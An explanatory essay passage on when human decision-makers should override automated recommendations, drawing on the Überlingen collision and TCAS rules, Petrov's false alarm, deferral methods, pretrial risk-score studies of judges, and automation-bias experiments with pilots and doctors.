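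The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided. Both crews received a traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. As its crew began descending, their system told them to climb, and in the same second the Boeing's system told its pilots to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the order. The Boeing's pilots followed their system, so both aircraft descended until they collided at 34,890 feet.

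The Tupolev crew had reasons to override the machine, although it was correct. The controller had authority over the airspace, and his order came first. He also told them that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. According to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, this may have made them believe in a third aircraft that their display did not show. BFU found that the international and national instructions for using the system were also incomplete and partly contradictory.

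The break-even rule shows why the controller's order was a poor reason for an override. Either error could kill everyone on board, so the two were about equally bad, and the crew needed to think the system was probably wrong. Suppose such a system gave wrong instructions 1% of the time. To justify an override, a conflicting order from the ground would have to be over 99 times as likely when the system was wrong as when it was right. But controllers couldn't see what the system had told the pilots, so they could easily contradict a correct instruction. Their radar also updates more slowly and less accurately than the onboard system, according to FlightGlobal, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. And the system's instructions were correct only if the two aircraft moved in opposite directions, so an override by one crew undermined the instruction to the other.

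A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan the year before. A controller confused two aircraft and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its captain kept descending after the system called for a climb, because he thought that climbing again might stall the aircraft. The 747 passed within about 135 metres of a DC-10, and nine people on the 747 were seriously injured. Japanese investigators calculated that following the system would have separated the aircraft by about 1,600 feet. The airline's manual had required pilots to comply unless they considered it unsafe, which left the decision to override to each pilot's judgment.

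In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures in response to both events. Pilots must now follow the system's instruction immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This applies even if they think they can see the other aircraft and believe it poses no threat, since they may be looking at the wrong one. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over the collision system, which was not built to assess those dangers.

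Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, once a pilot reports an instruction from the system, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Before the system gives an instruction, the controller is in charge, and *ACAS Bulletin 22* criticises pilots who ignored controllers and manoeuvred after only a traffic warning. Regulators settled in advance who has the final say at each moment because a crew with 36 seconds left, as at Überlingen, can't work it out for themselves.

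Some crews still failed to follow the system after the rule changed. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reviewed 90 cases in 2015 in which aircraft came too close together. Seven were in the most serious category, and in two of those a crew had failed to follow the system. The system also had a flaw. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, describes a weakness in how it reversed an instruction during an encounter, which experts then worked to correct. Flight Safety Foundation's *Upgrading TCAS* (2008) reports that a European research project urged airlines to adopt two improvements quickly. The rules leave pilots almost no room to override the system in individual cases, but experts can still correct it for every aircraft that uses it.

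### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known example of a person who rightly overrode a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* describes how Petrov paused despite protocol and reported the incident as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

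Petrov had good reasons to doubt the alarm. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, had found nothing after several minutes.

There was also a statistical reason to doubt the alarm, whether or not Petrov thought of it in these terms. If a real attack occurs on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000, the system is right on 99.9% of nights, yet about 99% of its alarms are false. The error rate that matters for an override is the rate for the recommendation the machine has just given, and it can be extremely high for alarms about very rare events.

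The consequences of each error also favored dismissing the alarm. Passing on a false alarm as real could have contributed to a nuclear war, while dismissing a real one would have deprived Soviet leaders of a few minutes of warning. How close the incident came to war is disputed. On one view, Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, so a mistaken report would probably not have led to a launch. If that is right, passing on the false alarm would have been less dangerous than the popular story suggests, but dismissing a real attack would also have mattered less, because the plan did not depend on those minutes.

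Petrov could also wait for the radar, which the Tupolev crew could not do. If waiting does little harm and better evidence is coming, a person doesn't have to choose immediately between following the machine and overriding it. But one correct decision can't show how often officers in Petrov's position would be right, and justifying a policy of dismissing alarms on instinct would require a much longer record.

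### Choosing which cases a person reviews

Petrov and the Tupolev crew had to react to whatever their machines put out. Designers can instead have the machine refer doubtful cases to a person and decide the others itself. In the simplest version, called the reject option, the machine estimates its chance of error and refers the case when that chance is too high. Suppose a wrong answer costs £100 and a specialist's review costs £10. If the specialist is always right, the machine should refer every case in which its chance of error is above 10%. If the specialist gets 5% of those cases wrong, referring one costs £15 on average, and the cut-off rises to 15%.

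This version treats the specialist as equally good at every case. Learning-to-defer methods also use data on which cases people get right. If the machine has a 20% chance of error on a scan but doctors get 30% of such scans wrong, the machine should keep the case, even though it is unsure. If it has a 10% chance of error on another scan and doctors have a 1% chance, it should pass the scan on, provided errors are serious enough. A fixed cut-off at a 15% chance of machine error would get both wrong. Tan, Sagan and colleagues describe two ways to build such a system in *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026). Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides who handles each case, while Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar trained a system to do well as a team with people.

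Deferral saves time but can't replace the power to override. A machine that has no data on broken legs will assign the same confidence to its prediction for Professor Glotz's Friday as for any other, so it will not pass the case to a person. Somebody who knows about the leg still has to be able to override the prediction.

Tan and colleagues divide the work within a single case. Their example is the review of scientific papers, which they split into ten aspects such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. A language model scores all ten, and a human reviewer is asked about only a few. To choose them, the method estimates how much a person's judgement of each aspect would add to what the model has already provided. In the simplest form, for a single aspect *j*, the value of asking is

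β*_j*² × Var(*H_j*⊥)

where *H_j*⊥ is the part of the human score that the model's scores can't predict, Var is how much that part varies between papers, and β*_j* is how strongly it relates to the paper's overall score. Asking a person is worthwhile when both numbers are large.

The size of the disagreement between person and machine doesn't by itself determine whether human review is useful. If a model scores every paper two points too high for clarity, the disagreement is large, but subtracting two fixes it without a reviewer. If the model gives nearly every paper the same score for evidence while human scores range widely, the average disagreement may be small, yet a reviewer has a lot to add. Likewise, an error that recurs in every case calls for correcting the tool rather than overriding each decision.

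Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They predicted each paper's average reviewer score, on a scale from 1 to 10. Predictions that used only aspect scores from one language model, GPT-5-mini, were off by about 0.70 points on average. The error was 0.481 with human judgements of all ten aspects, and 0.475 with the model's scores plus human judgements of just three, which were always the strength of the evidence, originality and significance. Choosing instead the aspects on which the model and the reviewers were likely to disagree most worked clearly worse.

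GPT-5-mini was a poor judge on its own. When asked directly whether to accept each paper, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 that the conference had rejected. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose inexpensive models, and a stronger one might do better. But the result shows that a machine whose recommendations are nearly useless can still help a person make better use of limited time, if its scores are combined with the right human judgements.

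The results are probably optimistic, because Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from old reviews instead of asking reviewers, and the same reviews supplied the scores they were predicting. When they took the judgements from one reviewer and predicted the other reviewers' scores, asking about three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using the model alone and adding all ten human judgements. This supports the choice of aspects, but it measures agreement with past reviewers, who may have been wrong.

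The method also never selected ethics for human review. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so human scores for ethics hardly varied and the formula gave them almost no weight. A rare ethical problem could still be the most important fact about a paper. Tan and colleagues recommend that conferences decide in advance to have people review such aspects, which adds one question per paper and barely affects accuracy. They also recommend a full human review of some papers chosen at random, to catch errors in aspects that people would otherwise not check. They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer who answers only three questions still has to read the paper.

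## Do judges improve on risk scores when they override them?

To tell whether a judge's overrides help, researchers need to know how many of them were right. They can check this when the judge releases a defendant the algorithm recommended detaining, because they can see whether the defendant returns to court and avoids rearrest. When the judge detains a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing, they can't observe what the defendant would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

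Ignoring the unknown outcomes of jailed defendants can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Suppose an algorithm would release 80 of 100 defendants. A judge releases 70 of those 80 and jails the other ten. Seven of the 70 commit an offence, a rate of 10%. The rate if all 80 had been released could be anywhere from 9% (7 in 80), if none of the jailed ten would have offended, to 21% (17 in 80), if all of them would have. Matching the ten with released defendants who have the same scores can't reliably show how many would have offended, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons that the records don't show.

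### Two ways round the missing outcomes

One solution uses the differences between lenient and strict judges. Many courts assign cases in rotation, so chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets. Suppose three judges see similar groups of defendants with low scores. The first releases 80% of them, and 12% of those released fail. The second releases 90%, and 13% fail. The third releases 95%, and 13.5% fail. The failure rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so a judge who released everybody would see about 14% fail. An algorithm that released the whole group would have the same failure rate. The method works best when some judges release nearly everyone, because the trend then has to be extended only slightly beyond the data.

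The other solution is to let chance decide whether the judge sees the score. This measures how the score affects a judge's decisions.

### Judges against algorithms

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with an algorithm and found that the judges did much worse. The algorithm combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, to predict what defendants would do if released. In a simulation, releasing the defendants whom the algorithm ranked safest cut crime by up to about 25% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the number of people in jail by about 42% with no increase in crime. A national dataset gave similar results.

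Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem was judges treating noise as signal. But their simulation had a machine deciding alone, so it doesn't show whether a judge who has seen the machine's score should ever depart from it.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan used a different test on 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. A judge passes if their decisions are consistent with minimising expected costs, given accurate beliefs about who will fail to appear. According to estimates from the 2024 paper quoted by Courthouse News, at least 32% of judges fail the test, and at least 20% consistently misjudge the risk posed by defendants with certain characteristics. These figures are minimum shares of judges, so they don't support the news report's suggestion that an algorithm would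 be 20% more accurate. Rambachan considers the effects of full automation ambiguous because they depend on what policymakers want.

### Sixty-two judges with a score in front of them

The study by Angelova and colleagues is the most direct test of overrides. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The court sits day and night, and judges rotate through its shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. The judges generally decided from the pretrial report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. The researchers had those reports, so they could see most of what the judges saw.

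A plain comparison of failure rates would confuse skill with leniency. Suppose a judge releases 90% of defendants. At its official cut-off the algorithm would release only 84.5%, which might give it a lower failure rate simply because it released fewer risky people. Angelova and colleagues therefore move the algorithm's cut-off until it releases 90% too. They then compare the two misconduct rates, meaning the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest:

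effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them scores zero. Any other score comes from choosing different people to release.

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, a substantial gap when the overall rate was 15.9%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse even than releasing the same number of people at random. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper, while the abstract of the later journal version repeats the 90% and the 10%. The 69% is the least certain of these numbers because its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

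A judge who does worse than a lottery must be jailing people who are safer, on average, than the ones the judge releases. The city's totals also suggest this pattern. Angelova and colleagues estimate that if judges had released every defendant, 14.7% would have failed, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the other 17% would have had a failure rate of only about 9%. That figure is imprecise, because raising the 14.7% by one point, its standard error, would raise the 9% to almost 15%. Even so, the totals offer little evidence that the judges were picking out the dangerous defendants.

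Because judges were assigned to cases almost at random, the estimates hardly change with what one assumes about the people in jail. Without that assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. In one check, the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made the most favourable assumption about the remaining defendants, and at least 87% of judges still did worse.

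Almost the same share of judges, 91%, did worse than the algorithm when Angelova and colleagues weighted each failure by its cost to society, to allow for judges who cared more about preventing serious crimes than missed hearings. At least 74% of judges did worse in every group when defendants were divided by race, age, education or severity of charge. Bad luck alone doesn't explain the result, because judges who were one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

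### What the better judges do differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10% with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues compare the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. I will call these two groups the weaker and the stronger judges.

The stronger judges did not override risk scores less often than the others. Experience, sex, party and a law degree made no clear difference either. Only a background in police work mattered, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges.

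Both groups also treated the recorded facts nearly the same way. For example, each was 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the risk score alone would imply. To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues built an algorithm to imitate each group, using only the facts the risk score uses. The two imitations performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the risk score.

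The weaker judges did much worse than a formula that imitated their decisions. The misconduct rate under their decisions was 3.5 points higher than under the risk score, and their habits in using the recorded facts accounted for only 0.7 of those points. Most of Goldberg's psychologists were likewise less accurate than formulas that copied them. The stronger judges did better than the formula that imitated them, and their decisions led to a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the risk score's. They seem to have had useful private information, while the weaker judges mostly added noise.

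The pretrial reports suggest that some of that noise came from weaker judges giving the wrong weight to facts about defendants. They were more reluctant than stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number, although lacking one predicted little. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors, even though those factors did predict misconduct.

Weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. A defendant usually has to pay 10% of the bail to get out, and neither the score nor the report contains anything about the defendant's finances. A judge who misjudges what a defendant can pay may jail a harmless person or free a dangerous one. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger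 ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographics such as race.

The clearest example of noise is how judges react after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had ordered the release. Yet over the next four shifts, the release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points among weaker judges and hardly changed among stronger ones. Across all judges, it fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by under 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among the defendants they released did not detectably fall, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

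Part of the stronger judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set for release rather than from better prediction. If supervision or treatment makes people less likely to offend, a judge who orders more of it will have a lower misconduct rate than one who releases the same people with less. The comparison with the algorithm doesn't separate this effect from skill at prediction. Other judges could copy those conditions without overriding the score.

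### The trial in Dane County

The Wisconsin trial used the other solution, which was to provide the score at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the PSA scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

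The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The counts below come from Ben-Michael and colleagues, and the agreement rates are calculated from those counts.

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
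| PSA chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

By coincidence, the judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group. Showing the judge the PSA changed which people got these bonds more than it changed how many did. Even when shown the PSA, the judge overrode 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond, close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city.

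Showing the judge the PSA did not measurably improve decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues (*PNAS*, September 2025) count a decision as wrong if the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well, or grants a signature bond to someone who then fails. The share of wrong decisions did not change significantly, whether failure meant a missed hearing, a new offence or a new violent offence. When the PSA recommended cash bail, a correct override meant granting a signature bond to someone who would behave well. Seeing the recommendation didn't clearly improve the judge's ability to identify those people.

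However, the trial could not have found a large benefit, because the judge's agreement with the PSA rose by only 5.6 percentage points. If the printout only ever moved the judge towards the PSA, it changed about one decision in 18. Even if every change was an improvement, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 points.

Replacing the judge with the PSA would have made matters worse by this measure, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. That result was first reported in October 2024, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe all these results as an illustration of their method because the data are interim, covering the first 12 of the roughly 30 months in which the trial assigned cases.

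### What a risk score leaves out

Judges in Utah were harsher than the PSA. In a trial of 9,855 cases in four counties there, Imai and colleagues found that when judges did not see the PSA, 52.7% of cases ended in cash bail even though the PSA recommended release. When judges saw it, that figure fell to 46.1%, and release without cash bail rose from about 18% of cases to about 24%. The tool made judges noticeably more lenient, unlike in Dane County.

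It is harder to say whether the judges were wrong to demand bail so often. When they did not see the PSA, 14.0% of the defendants who received cash bail against its advice were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom both the PSA and the judge would release. These raw figures could mean that the judges spotted riskier people whom the score missed, or that bail itself did harm, for instance by keeping people in jail until they lost their jobs.

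Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score can't settle such questions because it leaves out what the intervention would change. It estimates the chance of a new offence if the judge releases the defendant, and gives no estimate of the chance under cash bail. They sort defendants into four groups:

- **Safe** defendants would not offend under either decision.
- **Preventable** cases would offend after release but not after cash bail.
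- **Backlash** cases would offend only if the judge imposed cash bail.
- **Hopeless** cases would offend under either decision.

Let *r₀* be the chance of an offence after release and *r₁* the chance after cash bail. Preventable and hopeless cases together make up *r₀*, while backlash and hopeless cases make up *r₁*. Subtracting one from the other gives

*r₀* − *r₁* = P(preventable) − P(backlash)

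Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of offending after release, and so receive the same risk score. Cash bail would cut the chance to 10% for one and raise it to 45% for the other. It would prevent 30 offences among 100 people like the first and add 5 among 100 people like the second.

Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" based on the outcomes of both release and bail. It assigns a value to each decision for each of the four groups of defendants, so a county could, for example, treat needless bail for a safe defendant as especially bad. An ordinary risk score is the special case that uses only the outcome after release.

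The proposal gives a judge a reason to override even a perfectly accurate risk score. If a defendant is likely to offend but bail would make no difference, the high score is a poor argument for bail. Such cases may be common. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Ouss and Stevenson that found no evidence that money bail deters misconduct among people who are out of jail. If that is right, bail prevents offences only by detaining people who can't pay it.

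A triage score is much harder to build than a risk score, because *r₁* has its own missing outcomes. Imai and colleagues assume that when two defendants have the same file, any difference in the judge's decision is unrelated to their risk. This is more believable in Utah than in most places, because judges there decided from papers alone and the researchers had the same papers. The assumption would be hard to defend in a court where the judge hears from the defendant. Imai and colleagues have not built a triage score for any court. A judge who claims to know that bail won't work on a particular defendant is making a forecast that needs checking like any other.

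### How a recommendation shields a judge from blame

Judges may also follow or override a machine to protect themselves. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tests this using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there already had a prediction of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how risk was calculated.

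Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, for whom leniency was not recommended. The recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk. Part of the increase may have come from another part of the policy, which required judges to consider the predictions. But Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a score to know that these defendants were low-risk.

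Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation to release a defendant who then commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Suppose a judge treats a new crime as four times as bad as a needless detention, and so detains anyone whose risk of committing one is above 20%. If following a recommendation to release halves the blame for a crime, the judge treats it as only twice as bad and detains only defendants whose risk is above 33%. The judge would then release a defendant with a 25% risk, even though the judge's prediction hasn't changed.

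The Kentucky results fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they took it as a sign of what policymakers wanted, and Albright cites a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which recommendations can change a decision-maker's preferences directly. Evidence from elections makes the blame explanation more plausible. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed.

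Fear of blame can therefore discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. A judge can point to the tool after following a wrong recommendation, but not after a well-founded override that turns out badly. In Kentucky, this protection from blame favoured release and may have corrected excessive caution. If a tool recommended detention, the same protection would make needless detention even more attractive, because nobody can see what the defendant would have done if released.

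### Why the studies point in different directions

The algorithm did better than nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city, yet the PSA did worse than the judge in Dane County. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the threshold for cash bail. The PSA recommended cash bail in 335 of the 948 Dane County cases where the judge saw it, and the judge imposed it in 243. Ben-Michael and colleagues' main measure counts needless bail and a failed release as equally bad, so the harsher decision-maker scores worse whenever most defendants would behave well. Only about 5% of defendants in the trial went on to a new violent offence, so by this measure a rule of never demanding cash bail would be wrong in roughly one case in 20 and would score better than both the judge and the PSA.

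Angelova and colleagues remove this effect by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. They found that the algorithm ranked defendants better than most judges did, but this doesn't show whether its designers chose a good cut-off. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. A judge who leans towards release in every case may then improve on the tool's recommendations, despite being worse at telling defendants apart. Changing the cut-off for everyone would bring the same benefit without the judge's mistakes about individuals. Imai, Jiang and colleagues' early analysis suggests that this might apply in Dane County, since they found the PSA's recommendations unnecessarily severe unless the county considers new crimes sufficiently harmful.

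The tools and the judges' information differed too. The mid-Atlantic city developed its algorithm on its own defendants and kept it up to date, while the PSA uses the same nine facts everywhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that measured how well six pretrial tools separate people who fail from people who don't. The results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who will fail and one who won't, a tool at 0.7 scores the first higher about 70% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for a well-informed judge to improve on it. Lawyers in Dane County sometimes told the judge about a defendant's work and family, whereas in the mid-Atlantic city public defenders offered little and the prosecutor was almost never there. Better information may have helped the Wisconsin judge, though no study has tested this.

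Differences in the outcome matter most at sentencing, where predicting crime is only one of the judge's aims. Albright cites researchers, including Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that decision-makers may respond to a score differently depending on the defendant's age or social position. Stevenson and Doleac studied risk assessment in Virginia's criminal courts. Young people tend to have high risk scores, but many judges consider youth a reason for mercy. If a judge is lenient with a high-scoring 19-year-old for that reason, judging the decision by later arrests could make a lawful override look like a mistake.

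The studies answer different questions. Kleinberg and colleagues compared a machine with judges working without it, Angelova and colleagues compared a machine with judges who could override it, and the main result from Dane County compares judges' decisions with and without the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can beat judges on its own and still fail to improve their decisions, because they may disregard it. They conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The average effect could also be near zero if a few judges used the score well and many others overrode it badly, so such an average does not show that every judge's overrides are harmless.

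## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

A person who often overrides a machine may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. A bail judge who rejects half of the recommendations to detain may be rejecting good and bad ones alike. Researchers can test this more directly by planting errors in a machine's advice, because they then know which answers people should have rejected. Many such experiments have found automation bias.

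*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on five experiments, describes two forms of this bias. People make a commission error when they act on wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. For example, a judge might detain a harmless defendant because of a high score, despite reassuring facts in the file. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a judge overlooks a reported threat because the score has no violence flag.

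### The flight simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a founding experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They steered while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right.

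Of the 100 events over the eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

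The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid itself was right about 88 of them, so human supervision added almost nothing. Low trust in a machine evidently doesn't guarantee that people will check it, since these students weren't especially trusting. On average, they thought the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%.

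Professional pilots made similar mistakes in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers programmed a false engine-fire message, after reminding the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine. Yet the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. That makes the shutdowns harder to defend as caution, even though ignoring a real fire might be far worse than losing one engine needlessly.

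### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and usually confirms the machine's answer. Skitka and her colleagues also compare an automated aid to a teammate. People often work less hard in groups because they feel less responsible for the result, and they may hand responsibility to a machine in the same way. Some may also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do.

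The students' questionnaire answers fit the explanation about responsibility. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the students answered after the flights and may have been describing what they had already done.

A later experiment in Skitka's report tested whether a second person would help. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs missed just as much. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. Even the trained students followed about 43% of the wrong instructions, so a law that relies on making overseers aware of the problem may leave many errors uncorrected.

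Trust can also come from a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
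|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to these errors, because every radiologist saw them.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

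A machine that is rarely wrong gives people little practice at catching errors. Someone who reviews 50 cases has a 61% chance of encountering no errors if the machine is wrong in one case in 100, compared with 0.5% if it is wrong in one case in ten.

Checking also becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches any error that is there. Finding one error takes an average of 20 minutes of checking if the error rate is 10%, and more than three hours if it is 1%. Someone who stops checking may be using their time sensibly, unless the errors are very serious. This is a weak defence of the students in the simulator, who only had to look at another part of the screen.

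When the machine makes fewer errors, people's suspicions are also right less often, even if they doubt it in the same way as before, as in the earlier worked example. A person who keeps checking and finding that the machine was right has good reason to stop checking, and will then miss the rare error.

Experiments with planted errors are difficult to apply to ordinary work. They include far more errors than most organisations would tolerate, so they exaggerate how often automation bias does harm. They may also underestimate how likely people are to miss any one error, because participants who encounter several soon become more careful.

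### Doctors and language models

Language models may make errors harder to notice because their prose is equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

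Doctors who had the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who had the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three altered ones was probably larger, at about 28 points if the errors had no effect on the other three. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

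Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

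We can judge how well the doctors chose their overrides from the 219 decisions in which either the doctor's first answer or the model's was right, but not both.

| | Doctor followed the model | Doctor overrode the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right, doctor's first answer wrong** | 110 | 61 |
| **Model wrong, doctor's first answer right** | 17 | 31 |

Doctors followed wrong advice, the false reliance in the paper's title, 17 times and rejected correct advice 61 times. They ended up with the right answer in 141 of these decisions, but would have had it in 171 by always following the model. They showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, overriding 65% of the model's wrong answers and 36% of its right ones. That made them 1.8 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but if both errors are equally serious, the ratio needed to be at least 3.6 for the overrides to be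 worthwhile. Over all 736 decisions, the model alone would have been right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more than the doctors who used it.

Other trials also suggest that doctors underuse good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

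### Experts who resisted wrong advice

Some professionals notice a machine's mistakes in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare call screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the screeners sometimes saw incorrect risk scores. They were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval, according to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

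The screeners probably noticed because they had other information about the family and did not depend on the score. Their success is encouraging, but they were catching technical faults, which can produce a score that doesn't fit the recorded facts, much like the 37 pence on a bill of whole pounds. It may be much harder to see when a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular child.

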